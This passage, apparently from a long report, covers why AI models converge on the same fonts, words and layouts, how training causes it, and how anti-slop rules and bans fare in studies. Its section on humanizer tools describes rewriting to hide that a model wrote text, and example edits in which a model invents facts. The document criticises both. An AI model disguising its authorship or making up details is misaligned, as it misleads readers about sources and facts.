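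The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. The next step is to insert the reward from the first equation. Since exp(α log π_ref / β) equals π_ref^(α/β), the bias becomes an extra power of the reference model's probability. The noise term is the same for every answer to a request, so the scaling removes it. The result is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

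The exponent is 1 when there is no bias, so equally good answers keep their relative probabilities. Any positive bias raises it above 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

Suppose three fonts would suit a page equally well, and the reference model picks them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their sum, 0.160, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The match rate, which is the chance that two independent picks are the same font, rises from 0.38 to 0.64, even though the first font is no better than the others.

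The bias also makes it harder for a better but less common font to become the most likely choice. Without bias, the third font would need a quality advantage of 0.92β to become as likely as the first, because exp(0.92) is about 0.50/0.20. With an exponent of 3, it would need three times that advantage.

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating, measuring each answer's typicality by the average log-probability per token that a base model gave it. People tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised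 an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

In a test on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, against 50% for guessing. Agreement was weakest on summaries that people had judged and stronger on a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, so AI judges may well share the bias toward more probable text.

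This is good evidence that judges tend to prefer answers that have a high probability under a base model, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or relevance, and the more typical one may be more useful. The test on four datasets doesn't control for quality. The estimates of α also can't be plugged directly into the exponent, because they rest on a per-token average while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and because β varies between training runs. The exponent of 3 in the font example is illustrative. The derivation holds if its assumptions do, but how much of the sameness in today's models comes from this bias has to be inferred.

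The same formula allows mode collapse even without typicality bias. If β is small, exp(r/β) turns slight differences in reward into large differences in probability. For example, if one font scores 0.1 higher than another and β is 0.05, its probability relative to the other font increases more than sevenfold. Skobelev and colleagues cite recent theoretical work that also finds that the penalty alone doesn't preserve variety.

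Reward models, which score answers in place of human judges during training, may well give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers. The reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely among answers that people rated similarly. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because similar ratings leave less difference to predict. But if a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest, training will favour that answer.

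OpenAI has traced one of ChatGPT's verbal habits to a specific reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Responses in the optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

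As creatures such as goblins became more common in outputs written under the Nerdy instructions, they also became more common in outputs written without those instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. A general preference for familiar text is unlikely to have caused this habit, because goblins are not typical of helpful answers. Any quirk that a reward happens to favour can become part of a model's style.

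### Training on other models' outputs

OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward favours a quirk, the model produces it more often, and some of those outputs become training examples that make it more common still.

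Developers also fine-tune models on examples from other companies' models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) looks at how this affects variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The paper follows three versions built from the same base model. The Think version was fine-tuned on examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was trained on examples from more sources, including three OpenAI models. RL-Zero skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds.

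Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
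| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and only 4% in preference training, so typicality bias in preference training cannot be the main cause there. Preference training removed far more variety in the Instruct version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the fine-tuning data, because two teachers give a narrow range of answers, and once a model has learned that range, preference training has little variety left to remove. Their explanation fits the figures, but the versions differ in more than the number of teachers, so the experiment gives weaker evidence for why the variety disappeared than for where. All the versions are also fairly small models from one family.

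Losing some of this variety did no harm, because the base model's answers included more mistakes. Stories are harder to judge. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Their vocabulary also became more varied as the stories' meanings converged, so counting repeated words would have missed the convergence.

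Fine-tuning does not have to make a model repetitive. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned their four small models on human survey answers, and with enough examples all four had match rates close to those of the human respondents. This supports the view that the examples matter more than the method.

Shared training examples might also explain why models from different companies sound alike. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data sources or training on model-written text as possible causes, but leave the question open because most companies keep their training data secret. Training on model-written text is documented for the Olmo 3 family, which learned from the outputs of Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models.

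## What do anti-slop rules tell a model to do?

Most people who use a model cannot change its training data or its rewards. They can change the text that comes before a request, and the anti-slop rules that they put there come in four kinds. Someone who wants Claude to build a website for a bakery could write, for example:

- a ban: "Don't use Inter or purple gradients."
- a named replacement: "Set the headings in Newsreader."
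- a forced commitment: "Before you write any code, state the typeface, palette and layout, then keep to them."
- a self-check: "When the page is finished, look at a screenshot and fix anything that would suit any other shop just as well."

A ban removes options and shifts their probability to the remaining ones. Naming a replacement makes that option more likely. A forced commitment works because a model writes in order, so once it has written "hand-painted shop sign, cream and dark red", those words affect the probabilities of every colour and font that follows. A self-check lets the model review the finished page, which didn't exist when it wrote the first line.

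Most rule files mix several kinds of instructions. A model can fail to follow any of them, so the text of a rule shows only what its author wanted.

### Fonts, colours and layouts to avoid

In October 2025, Rajasekaran published a prompt that developers can add to a system prompt or to CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. It is less than a page long, and its four bans cover overused fonts (Inter, Roboto, Arial and the system fonts that come with a computer or phone), clichéd colours ("particularly purple gradients on white backgrounds"), predictable layouts, and cookie-cutter design that ignores the context.

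Some of these bans are much easier to follow than others. Anyone can check for the font Inter by searching the page's code for its name. A purple gradient is nearly as easy to find, although someone has to decide which shades count as purple. There is no such test for "predictable layouts", so Claude has to know which layouts people find predictable and then think of a better one.

Anthropic reused the four bans almost word for word in the first version of its Frontend Design skill, but changed "Avoid" to "NEVER". Anthropic reports 1,134,112 installs on the skill's plugin page. That means the paragraph of bans has spread widely, though the figure doesn't count users or web pages.

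Both texts also warn Claude against settling on the same choices "across generations", and both give the typeface Space Grotesk as an example. This is an odd instruction, because Claude normally can't see the pages it has built for other people and so can't know whether it has been using Space Grotesk too often. At most, it can treat the typeface as another banned font.

OpenAI published its own starter prompt, for GPT-5.4, in March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results* includes the full text. OpenAI rules out the same fonts as Anthropic and asks for "No purple bias or dark mode bias", but most of its rules concern layout. Cards are off by default, and an element shouldn't be a card if it would work just as well without its border, shadow, background or rounded corners. The first screen of a landing page should usually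 hold only the brand, one headline, one short sentence, one group of buttons and one dominant image. It can't include statistics, event listings or floating badges.

Because these rules describe what the page should look like, a model can follow them more easily than a ban on predictable layouts, but they also settle much of the design in advance. If two unrelated companies follow them, both their pages will open with a large picture, the company's name and a single headline. OpenAI makes an exception for existing websites, whose style the model should keep.

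Impeccable, the extension of Anthropic's skill mentioned earlier, has a far longer list of named faults, including cyan on a dark background, text filled with a gradient, cards inside other cards, a large rounded icon above every heading, and a rounded box with a thick coloured stripe down one side. Some of its other bans cover general design faults that have little to do with AI, such as grey text on a coloured background, which looks washed out, and phone versions that drop important functions. Following the whole list may therefore make a page easier to use without making it any more distinctive.

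Anthropic released its design tool, Claude Design, in April 2026. Linas Valiukas saved the browser traffic while the tool built a website for an invented surf-retreat company, and analysed it in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. The traffic contained a system prompt of 30,240 characters. The prompt's list of "slop" features includes aggressive gradients, rounded boxes with a coloured left border, the fonts from Rajasekaran's ban plus Fraunces, and pictures drawn in SVG, an image format that consists of code. Valiukas thinks Anthropic banned SVG drawings because Claude draws badly. The prompt suggests a labelled, striped placeholder instead. Valiukas recorded only one session, so other users may have received somewhat different instructions.

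### Words and constructions to avoid

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps, so readers can see when it introduced and dropped particular bans. The July 2024 prompts already told Claude not to open an answer with "Certainly" or use fillers such as "Of course!", "Absolutely!" and "Great!", according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. In a later prompt quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic told Claude to avoid "hackneyed imagery or metaphors or predictable rhyming schemes" in poems.

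Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, calls such instructions hot-fixes, quick patches that a company uses until it can fix the underlying problem. The prompt for Claude 3.7 had several, including the rule about poetry and an instruction to count letters one by one. Anthropic removed all of them from the prompt for Claude 4.0, and that model still counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly. Breunig concludes that Anthropic had almost certainly trained the old faults away. The test supports this for counting, but it isn't evidence that Claude's poems had improved. Anthropic also added new hot-fixes to the 4.0 prompt, including a rule against opening with flattery.

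One of the later bans, in the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6, covered the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped the rule for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer overused the words. The rule was back by July 2026, in the prompt for Opus 5. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, also found it among the additions for Fable 5.1 in September, and describes the wording as a response to a common complaint. If Willison was right about why Anthropic dropped the rule, later models had started overusing the words again.

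Anthropic explains the restored rule by saying that Claude is honest by default, so such words "come off as disingenuous". That reason could extend the ban beyond the listed words, because a model that applies it would drop "frankly" as well as "honestly". A model that only matches words will stop writing "honestly" but may start writing "frankly" instead.

Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian-language page that keeps dated versions of the English prompt, shows that Anthropic added a broader rule between July and the end of October. The rule requires Claude to write "plainly, the way a knowledgeable person would talk". It also bans asides between em dashes, the "not X, but Y" construction, sentences that use a colon to set up a reveal, scare quotes around invented labels, and stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat".

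Most of these are constructions, which a list of single words would miss. The last phrase is similar to "honestly", which Anthropic had already banned in the July version. That ban may well have left Claude free to use a related word for the same purpose. The prompt also contains em-dash asides in paragraphs about other subjects, so Claude reads examples of the punctuation along with the rule against it.

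The companies have not abandoned bans, but Anthropic was cutting them from its coding tool, Claude Code, in the same year that it added them to this chat app's prompt. Tariq Shihipar, who works on Claude at Anthropic, announced that the company had cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, he said that the new Fable 5 models did better with shorter prompts, and that examples tended to limit them. Anthropic was therefore replacing "do not do this" rules with information about the context.

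### The em dash

OpenAI's best-known change of this kind was meant to make ChatGPT stop using em dashes when users tell it to. People had long complained that the dashes made its text look machine-written, and that it kept using them after being told to stop. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that ChatGPT would now obey this request if users put it in their custom instructions, a settings field for standing preferences. He called the change a "small-but-happy win", as quoted in Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*. OpenAI confirmed it on Threads.

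OpenAI had promised only that ChatGPT would follow a user's ban on em dashes, not that it would stop using them by default, though some headlines suggested a broader change. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that the same request in an ordinary chat message might still fail. Neither Altman's post nor OpenAI's confirmation explained how the company had made the change. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.1, which it describes as easier to steer in personality, tone and formatting, so better training in following instructions is a plausible explanation.

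ChatGPT's default seems to have changed later, judging by its low count in *The Economist*'s August 2026 comparison. Those results don't show whether OpenAI trained the habit away, banned it in a system prompt, or did both.

The em dash is also unusually easy to ban, because software can find every one and a writer can almost always use a comma, a full stop or brackets instead. But replacing the dash leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. "The plan was simple, too simple" has the same dramatic pause as "The plan was simple — too simple". A model can also replace the dash with other characters that do the same job. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, lalitm found that Opus 5 wrote double hyphens in comments where Fable, in the same coding session, had written em dashes. No one has shown that a ban caused this.

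### What to use instead

A ban on Inter leaves well over a thousand other typefaces, and a model will default to one of those instead. Rajasekaran therefore wrote a second prompt, for typography alone, that bans Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and the system fonts and recommends 14 alternatives by purpose. For example, it recommends Playfair Display, Crimson Pro and Fraunces for an editorial look, and JetBrains Mono, Fira Code and Space Grotesk for a look that suggests code.

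One prompt recommends Space Grotesk, and the other uses it as the example of an overused font. Rajasekaran offers the two prompts as separate options, so they conflict only if a developer uses both. Fraunces went from recommended to overused between October 2025 and April 2026, probably because Claude had started to use it too often, though Anthropic gives no reason in the text that Valiukas quotes.

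A short list of replacements limits variety even if the model uses it evenly. If Claude picks each of three editorial fonts a third of the time, two editorial pages will share a font in a third of cases (3 × (1/3)² = 1/3). If it picks Fraunces 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, they will share a font in 66% of cases (0.8² + 2 × 0.1² = 0.66), which might be no improvement on the original default.

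Other positive directions don't name a product. Rajasekaran asks for strong contrasts in weight (the thickness of the letters, where 400 is normal and 700 is bold). Claude should combine 100 or 200 with 800 or 900, not 400 with 600. Sizes should jump by a factor of three or more, so a page with 16-pixel text gets headings of at least 48 pixels. These directions work with any typeface, but they still push every page towards thin text and very large, heavy headings.

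Rajasekaran also gives an example of a prompt that makes designs look alike on purpose. It locks Claude into a "solarpunk" theme, with greens, golds, earth tones and organic shapes, for developers who want a consistent look across several pages. A company needs the pages of its own website to match each other, but worries about them looking like everyone else's.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't always want a striking design. If a user of Claude Design gives no hint of a style, it should default to a plain look with Helvetica, slightly tinted blacks and whites, and at most two accent colours. But Rajasekaran asks Claude for pages that "surprise and delight". Both sets of instructions avoid purple gradients, so two rule files can share nearly all of their bans and still lead to opposite kinds of page.

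OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6.2*, leaves most design choices to the developer. It advises people who care about an interface's look to specify the images and typography, including a particular typeface if it matters, but it doesn't list good or bad fonts. Its sample prompt tells the model to use realistic images instead of SVG drawings and to remove decorative numbering, filler badges and text that repeats what the screen already makes clear. Unlike a universal list, this approach lets developers choose a design that suits their product, whether it's a bank or a toy shop, but it doesn't help those who don't know which typeface to ask for.

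Writing rules often replace a banned format with another way to arrange the same content. The prompts in Anthropic's *System Prompts* ban bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asks for them. Claude should instead write lists within sentences, as in "some things include: x, y, and z". Without this instruction, a model could obey the ban by writing a series of one-line paragraphs, which would still read as a list.

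### Rewriting by example

A humanizer is a skill file or program that rewrites text to remove signs of AI. Siqi Chen's *Humanizer*, which is widely copied, draws on Wikipedia's list of these signs. It describes 34 patterns, each with a short explanation and a passage before and after correction. The corrected passages show the model what kind of writing Chen wants in place of each pattern.

Many anti-slop rules are good editing advice. Under them, "Gallery 825 serves as LAAA's exhibition space" becomes "Gallery 825 is LAAA's exhibition space", and "features" and "boasts" become "has". These edits simplify the wording without adding information.

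In other pairs, the corrected version adds facts that the original doesn't contain. One original says that experts believe a river plays a crucial role in its ecosystem. The corrected version says that the river supports several endemic fish species, and credits a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In another pair, a company founded "sometime in the 1990s" becomes one founded in 1994, according to registration documents. A human editor could look these facts up, but a model that has only the draft would have to invent them. Chen tells the model to preserve the meaning, but these examples demonstrate the opposite and make the invented version look better.

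Some of Chen's corrections only make sense as ways to hide that a model wrote the text. Because models hyphenate consistently and people don't, Chen changes a "high-quality, data-driven report" to a "high quality, data driven report". The new version is no clearer, and many editors would put the hyphens back. Chen also treats the passive voice, which can make a sentence vague, as a sign of AI. But Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used passives that leave out who acted about half as often as human writers did, so removing more of them would have made its text less typical of human writing.

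Chen also wants the model to add personality, because text with all the signs of AI writing removed can be lifeless. Chen tells it to have opinions, vary the rhythm, say "I" where it fits and "let some mess in". One sentence Chen recommends as human-sounding is "I genuinely don't know how to feel about this", but Anthropic treats "genuinely" as a sign of Claude's writing and has banned it in several of its prompts.

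Another skill, *Avoid AI Writing*, covers much of the same ground but describes itself as "a writing-quality tool, not a verdict". It acknowledges that people write in these patterns too, especially when they are short of time or working in a second language. An editor using the list to improve prose can leave a harmless "crucial" alone, but someone using it to avoid suspicion has to remove the word, because readers might count it as evidence of AI writing.

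OpenAI's current writing advice, in its GPT-6.2 guide, doesn't use such a list. It suggests telling the model to use the active voice and the reader's own terminology, keep related details together, and supply background that an outside reader would lack. It also suggests telling the model to preserve the author's content and wording when editing existing text. That last instruction addresses a fault that a list of words can't catch. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models considerably changed the frequency of pronouns and adjectives even when asked for minimal edits.

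### Committing to a direction first

Unlike Rajasekaran's main prompt, the first Frontend Design skill requires Claude to consider the interface's purpose and users, its tone, its technical constraints and the one thing people will remember about it before coding. For the tone, Anthropic tells Claude to "pick an extreme" and offers 11 examples, including brutally minimal, maximalist chaos, retro-futuristic, art deco and soft pastel. Claude may go beyond the list, but it must choose a clear direction and carry it out precisely.

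Committing to a design direction first makes the parts of a page more likely to fit together. If Claude picks a typeface, then a background, then a button colour without a plan, it can fall back on its default every time. If it has first written that the page should look like an art deco cinema, Inter and a purple gradient both become less likely, even if no rule bans them. The commitment also guides choices that the rule's writer never thought of, such as the shape of a table or the wording of an error message.

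It doesn't ensure that Claude picks a different direction next time. If Claude used the 11 tones equally often, two pages would share a tone 9% of the time. If it used the editorial tone for half of its pages and spread the rest evenly across the other ten, this would rise to 27.5%. Each page would be more coherent than before, but many would look similar.

An extreme tone isn't always appropriate, either. People who visit a tax office's website want to find a form, and might not appreciate maximalist chaos. Anthropic partly allows for this by asking about purpose first and stating that restrained designs are as acceptable as bold ones. In a later rewrite of the skill, Anthropic replaced this opening with a role for Claude as the head of design at a small studio. The studio's client has already rejected templated proposals, and Claude should take one aesthetic risk that it can justify.

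Claude Design ties the commitment more closely to the user. According to Valiukas, its system prompt calls for at least ten questions before any code, and then for a statement of the fonts, palette, layout rhythm and section headings. Valiukas had written about 350 words on the surf business without mentioning colours, fonts or page structure. Most of the vibe-coding tools that Shin and colleagues examined would have filled those gaps with defaults without asking. Questions leave fewer gaps, but the user has to answer them. The system prompt also calls for several versions of a design, which is another way to seek variety.

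The site ended up with Instrument Serif, Figtree and JetBrains Mono, none of which is on the banned list. It is impossible to tell from one session whether the questions, the bans or the written commitment led to this result.

OpenAI uses the same order of work in a frontend skill for Codex, its coding agent. The model has to write down a visual idea, a content plan and an idea for how people will interact with the page before it starts coding.

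*DeSlop*, a small independent project by the.jacked.dev, takes the approach furthest. It argues that removing the signs of AI is not enough, and that swapping a purple gradient for a teal one only produces new slop. The skill has Claude examine an existing app, list its faults and write a half-page brief. The brief contains three words for the product's character, one bold feature, with everything else kept understated, and a full set of colours, sizes and other shared values. Claude waits for the user to approve the brief, then applies it to the whole app without changing what the app does.

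Impeccable's list of bans helps someone see what is wrong with a page. DeSlop also catalogues faults, but it tells the model to base each fix on the product, so a recipe app and an accounting program shouldn't end up looking alike. This is a sensible response to the problem with teal gradients. However, DeSlop has almost no public record. Its GitHub repository has one commit and no stars, which users give to projects they like, and its description reports no results.

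For prose, the nearest equivalent is a sample of the user's own writing. Chen lets users supply one, and the model has to note its sentence lengths, vocabulary, punctuation and paragraph openings before it rewrites anything. If the user writes "stuff", the model should not change it to "elements". Without a sample, the model falls back on the opinionated, slightly messy voice described above, which would be the same for all such users.

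### Checking the finished work

Rule files give a model different final checks. Under Impeccable, a page fails if people would immediately believe that AI had made it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prompt tests for individuality, and treats the branding as too weak if the first screen could belong to another company once the navigation bar is removed. DeSlop's final test is similar, and has the model return to the brief if the design could be any app in its category.

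A page can pass one test and fail the other. A plain white page with black Helvetica and a contact form might not look like AI, but it could belong to almost anyone. A purple chocolate brand's page might be unmistakably its own and still make visitors suspect a model because of its gradient. The first test matters for avoiding accusations of using AI, and the second for getting customers to remember the company.

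Valiukas watched Claude Design check a site it had built. After the main agent finished, a second copy of Claude separately opened the pages, took screenshots and inspected the code. It reported that a photo on one page had failed to load, and the main agent replaced it. Valiukas later tested all 17 photo addresses in the finished site and found another broken one, in the gallery, that the checker had missed.

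Valiukas considers this the most valuable part of the system, and it probably did prevent an obvious embarrassment. But the reported message contained nothing about fonts, colours or whether the site looked like AI. A photograph either loads or doesn't, but slop is harder to check for because the checker has to share the taste of the people who will see the page. In the study by Shaib and colleagues, language models couldn't identify slop reliably, and even the copy-editors barely agreed.

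Chen handles this with a leading question. After the first rewrite, the model must explain what makes the text "so obviously AI generated" and then revise it again. The question assumes that something is wrong, so the model is likely to find something even in a paragraph that was already fine. But it also makes the model check the whole text, which can catch faults that none of the 34 patterns covers. A more cautious version would let the model answer that nothing needs changing.

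Software can do some of this checking by searching the final text for a list of words, or the final code for the font name "Inter", and it will find every match. A model is more useful for bans that software can't test, such as the one on predictable layouts, but its judgement is also least reliable on those bans.

### The same passage under a ban and a positive instruction

Here is an invented announcement in the style that these rules try to prevent:

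> The reopening of the Marlow Street library marks a pivotal moment for the neighbourhood. It's not just a building, it's a vibrant hub for learning, connection and growth — a testament to what a community can achieve.

Suppose a rule bans "pivotal", "vibrant", "testament", em dashes and sentences of the form "It's not just X, it's Y". An editor who follows the rule and changes nothing else might produce this:

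> The reopening of the Marlow Street library is an important event for the neighbourhood. The building is a lively centre for learning, connection and growth, and it shows what a community can achieve.

The passage no longer contains any banned items. It is slightly plainer, and a reader looking for signs of AI writing would find fewer. But "pivotal" has become "important", "vibrant" has become "lively", and the list of three abstract nouns remains because nobody banned it. The reader still doesn't know when the library opens. A longer list could ban "lively" too, but the next version might then call the library "bustling".

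Now suppose the instruction is positive: "Tell local residents what has changed and what they can do there. Use only the facts in the notes." The notes record that the library closed for 14 months of roof repairs, reopens on 3 March, will stay open until 8 pm on weekdays, and has a new room that local groups can use free of charge. The result might be:

> The Marlow Street library reopens on 3 March after 14 months of roof repairs. It will stay open until 8 pm on weekdays, and local groups can use its new meeting room for free.

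This version also avoids all the banned items, although none of them were in the instruction. "Vibrant" was no longer useful once the sentence had to give residents information. The change in content matters more than the change in vocabulary, and it came from the notes as much as from the instruction. Without the notes, an honest writer following the same instruction could say little more than that the library is reopening. A model might instead make up a date and a meeting room, as in Chen's example of the river survey.

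The positive version still doesn't prevent a model from adding that the library is a vibrant hub, and a model with a strong habit might do so. If the library published a notice every week, the notices might also all begin the same way, with a name and a date. Adding a short ban would deal with the stray "vibrant". The repeated opening would do less harm, since people who read library notices mostly want to know the date.

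## What happens when a model is told to avoid something?

Suppose a developer adds the rule "Don't use Inter" to a system prompt and is still unhappy with the pages. The model may be using Inter as often as before. It may be using Inter more often, because the rule itself puts the word "Inter" in the prompt. Or it may have stopped using Inter and started setting every page in Space Grotesk.

Each of these failures needs a different test. Counting how often Inter appears will show whether the model disobeys the rule, but showing that the rule backfired requires a comparison with the same requests run without it. Neither test would detect the switch to Space Grotesk, since every page would count as a success. Someone has to look at many pages together to notice it.

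### The pink elephant problem

The idea that bans backfire comes from psychology experiments, which found that people who try not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in chatbots. They had a model write conversations that led naturally to one of a pair of similar things, such as Nike and Adidas. A system prompt then told the chatbot not to mention that one and to discuss the other instead.

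Without an instruction to avoid the subject, every model mentioned it in about a third of its replies. With the instruction, the rate rose from 33% to 36% for OpenHermes-7B and stayed at 34% for OpenHermes-13B, but fell from 33% to 25% for Llama-2-13B-Chat and to 13% for GPT-4.

The two OpenHermes models mostly ignored the ban. The rise of three percentage points, with a reported uncertainty of 1.3 points, is only weak evidence that the ban backfired. This ban was also harder to obey than a ban on a font, because some users asked directly about the forbidden subject. Castricato and colleagues then trained both OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, only one of which mentioned the forbidden subject. Their rates under the ban fell to 17% and 15%, which suggests that models can learn to obey bans in general, including bans on subjects that didn't appear in training.

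Paech and colleagues cite this study when they write that listing banned vocabulary in a prompt has limited effect and may backfire. But even in 2024, the strongest model cut its mentions of what it was told to avoid by more than half, and all the models in the study are now long out of date.

### How well do newer models obey a single ban?

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) tested a ban on em dashes. Four models wrote essays on everyday topics, first without style rules, then with a rule against Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points, and then with "Do not use em dashes" added to that rule. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

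| Rules in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style rules | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ban reduced em dashes in the two older models' output but did not eliminate them. Even with the ban, GPT-4.1 used them at a higher rate than the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published human-written essays, although those essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1's rate under the ban was 6.97. The two newer models used no em dashes under the ban, though GPT-5.4 used few without it.

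Freeburg counted only the em dash character, so a model that replaced every dash with a double hyphen, as lalitm saw Opus 5 do in code comments, would score zero. The figures therefore show whether models avoided the character, not whether their sentences lost the dramatic pauses.

A word ban is harder to obey when the word is central to the subject, as in the party game Taboo, where players describe a word without using five closely related ones. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tested two models on 194 cards from the Italian version. Google's small model Gemma 3 4B avoided all the forbidden words on 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't list them, and on 91.2% when it did. With the list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4% when it could reason before answering and 72.2% when it couldn't. With neither the list nor reasoning, it reached 24.7%.

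These results are hard to reconcile with a strong pink elephant effect. The prompt named words that the model was already likely to use, and the model used them much less often. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's only remaining errors were related forms of the forbidden words, which the rules also excluded. Someone who bans "honestly" may still see "honest".

Obeying the prompt may have made the descriptions less useful. When Gemma guessed from its own descriptions, the right answer was among its ten most likely words for 33 cards if software had blocked the forbidden words during writing, but for only 22 if the prompt had listed them. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given a list of forbidden words writes more cautiously, which makes its descriptions vaguer. The finding is tentative because the difference is only 11 cards.

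### Long lists of rules

Most anti-slop files contain many rules. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to 12 rules at a time, drawn from 36 types that software can check. The rules included using exactly three paragraphs, making each sentence longer than the last and leaving out a particular word.

The models obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time on average across all the tests. Of the 36 types of rule, this was the one where compliance fell least as other rules were added. Compliance fell about twice as fast for rules about structure as for rules about words. Vasileva's explanation is that a model has to keep track of a rule such as a word count throughout a text, but needs to track little to leave out one word.

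Even so, the models rarely followed every rule in a long list. Once there were seven rules, even the best model, GPT-5.5, followed all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so the chance of following all the rules is roughly the product of the chances of following each one. A model that follows each of eight rules 90% of the time will follow all eight only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

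Chen's *Humanizer* lists 34 patterns. If a model avoided each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, about half of its texts would still contain at least one (1 − 0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50), though the average would be 0.68 patterns per text. That would be a good result for someone who wants better prose, but not for someone whose readers treat a single tell as proof of AI writing. Real failure rates would depend on how strongly the model tends towards each pattern, and in most texts it would not have occasion to use all 34.

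Other anti-slop rules tell the model to plan before writing or to check and revise its answer, and Vasileva tested both approaches. Planning didn't increase the number of rules the model could follow. Checking and revising raised the share of fully correct answers by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, but didn't help Claude Opus 4.7. The rules in these tests all had clear right answers, so checking a page for "predictable layouts" would presumably be harder.

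Models also don't always obey a ban when it contradicts another rule. Vasileva gave the models some pairs of rules that no text could satisfy. When told to avoid digits but include numbers that add up to a given sum, the models obeyed the ban 91% of the time. When told to avoid the letter "e" but include the word "telephone", they included the word 73% of the time and never obeyed the ban.

### When does a ban backfire?

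The clearest evidence that telling a model to avoid a word can backfire comes from a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave it 2,500 sentences to complete with a single word, such as "The capital of France is ___". Each prompt also forbade the natural answer, with instructions such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer."

Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the forbidden answer if there were no ban. The chance that the model broke the ban rose with P₀, roughly according to

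chance of breaking the ban = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

This gives 17% when P₀ is 0.5 and 39% when it is 0.9. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers when the word's P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8.

Anti-slop rules ban words and fonts that a model strongly favours, and those are the bans it is most likely to break. But banning such words still helped a great deal, because the model would otherwise have used them at least 80% of the time.

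To find out whether the bans backfired, Rana compared each word's probability with and without the ban. The model's most likely answer broke the ban in 624 of the 2,500 cases. In 27% of these failures, the ban raised the word's probability. In 40%, it lowered the probability noticeably but not enough, and in 33% it made little difference. The ban also raised the word's probability in 13% of the successes, though the model still gave another answer. Altogether, the ban raised the probability in about one case in six.

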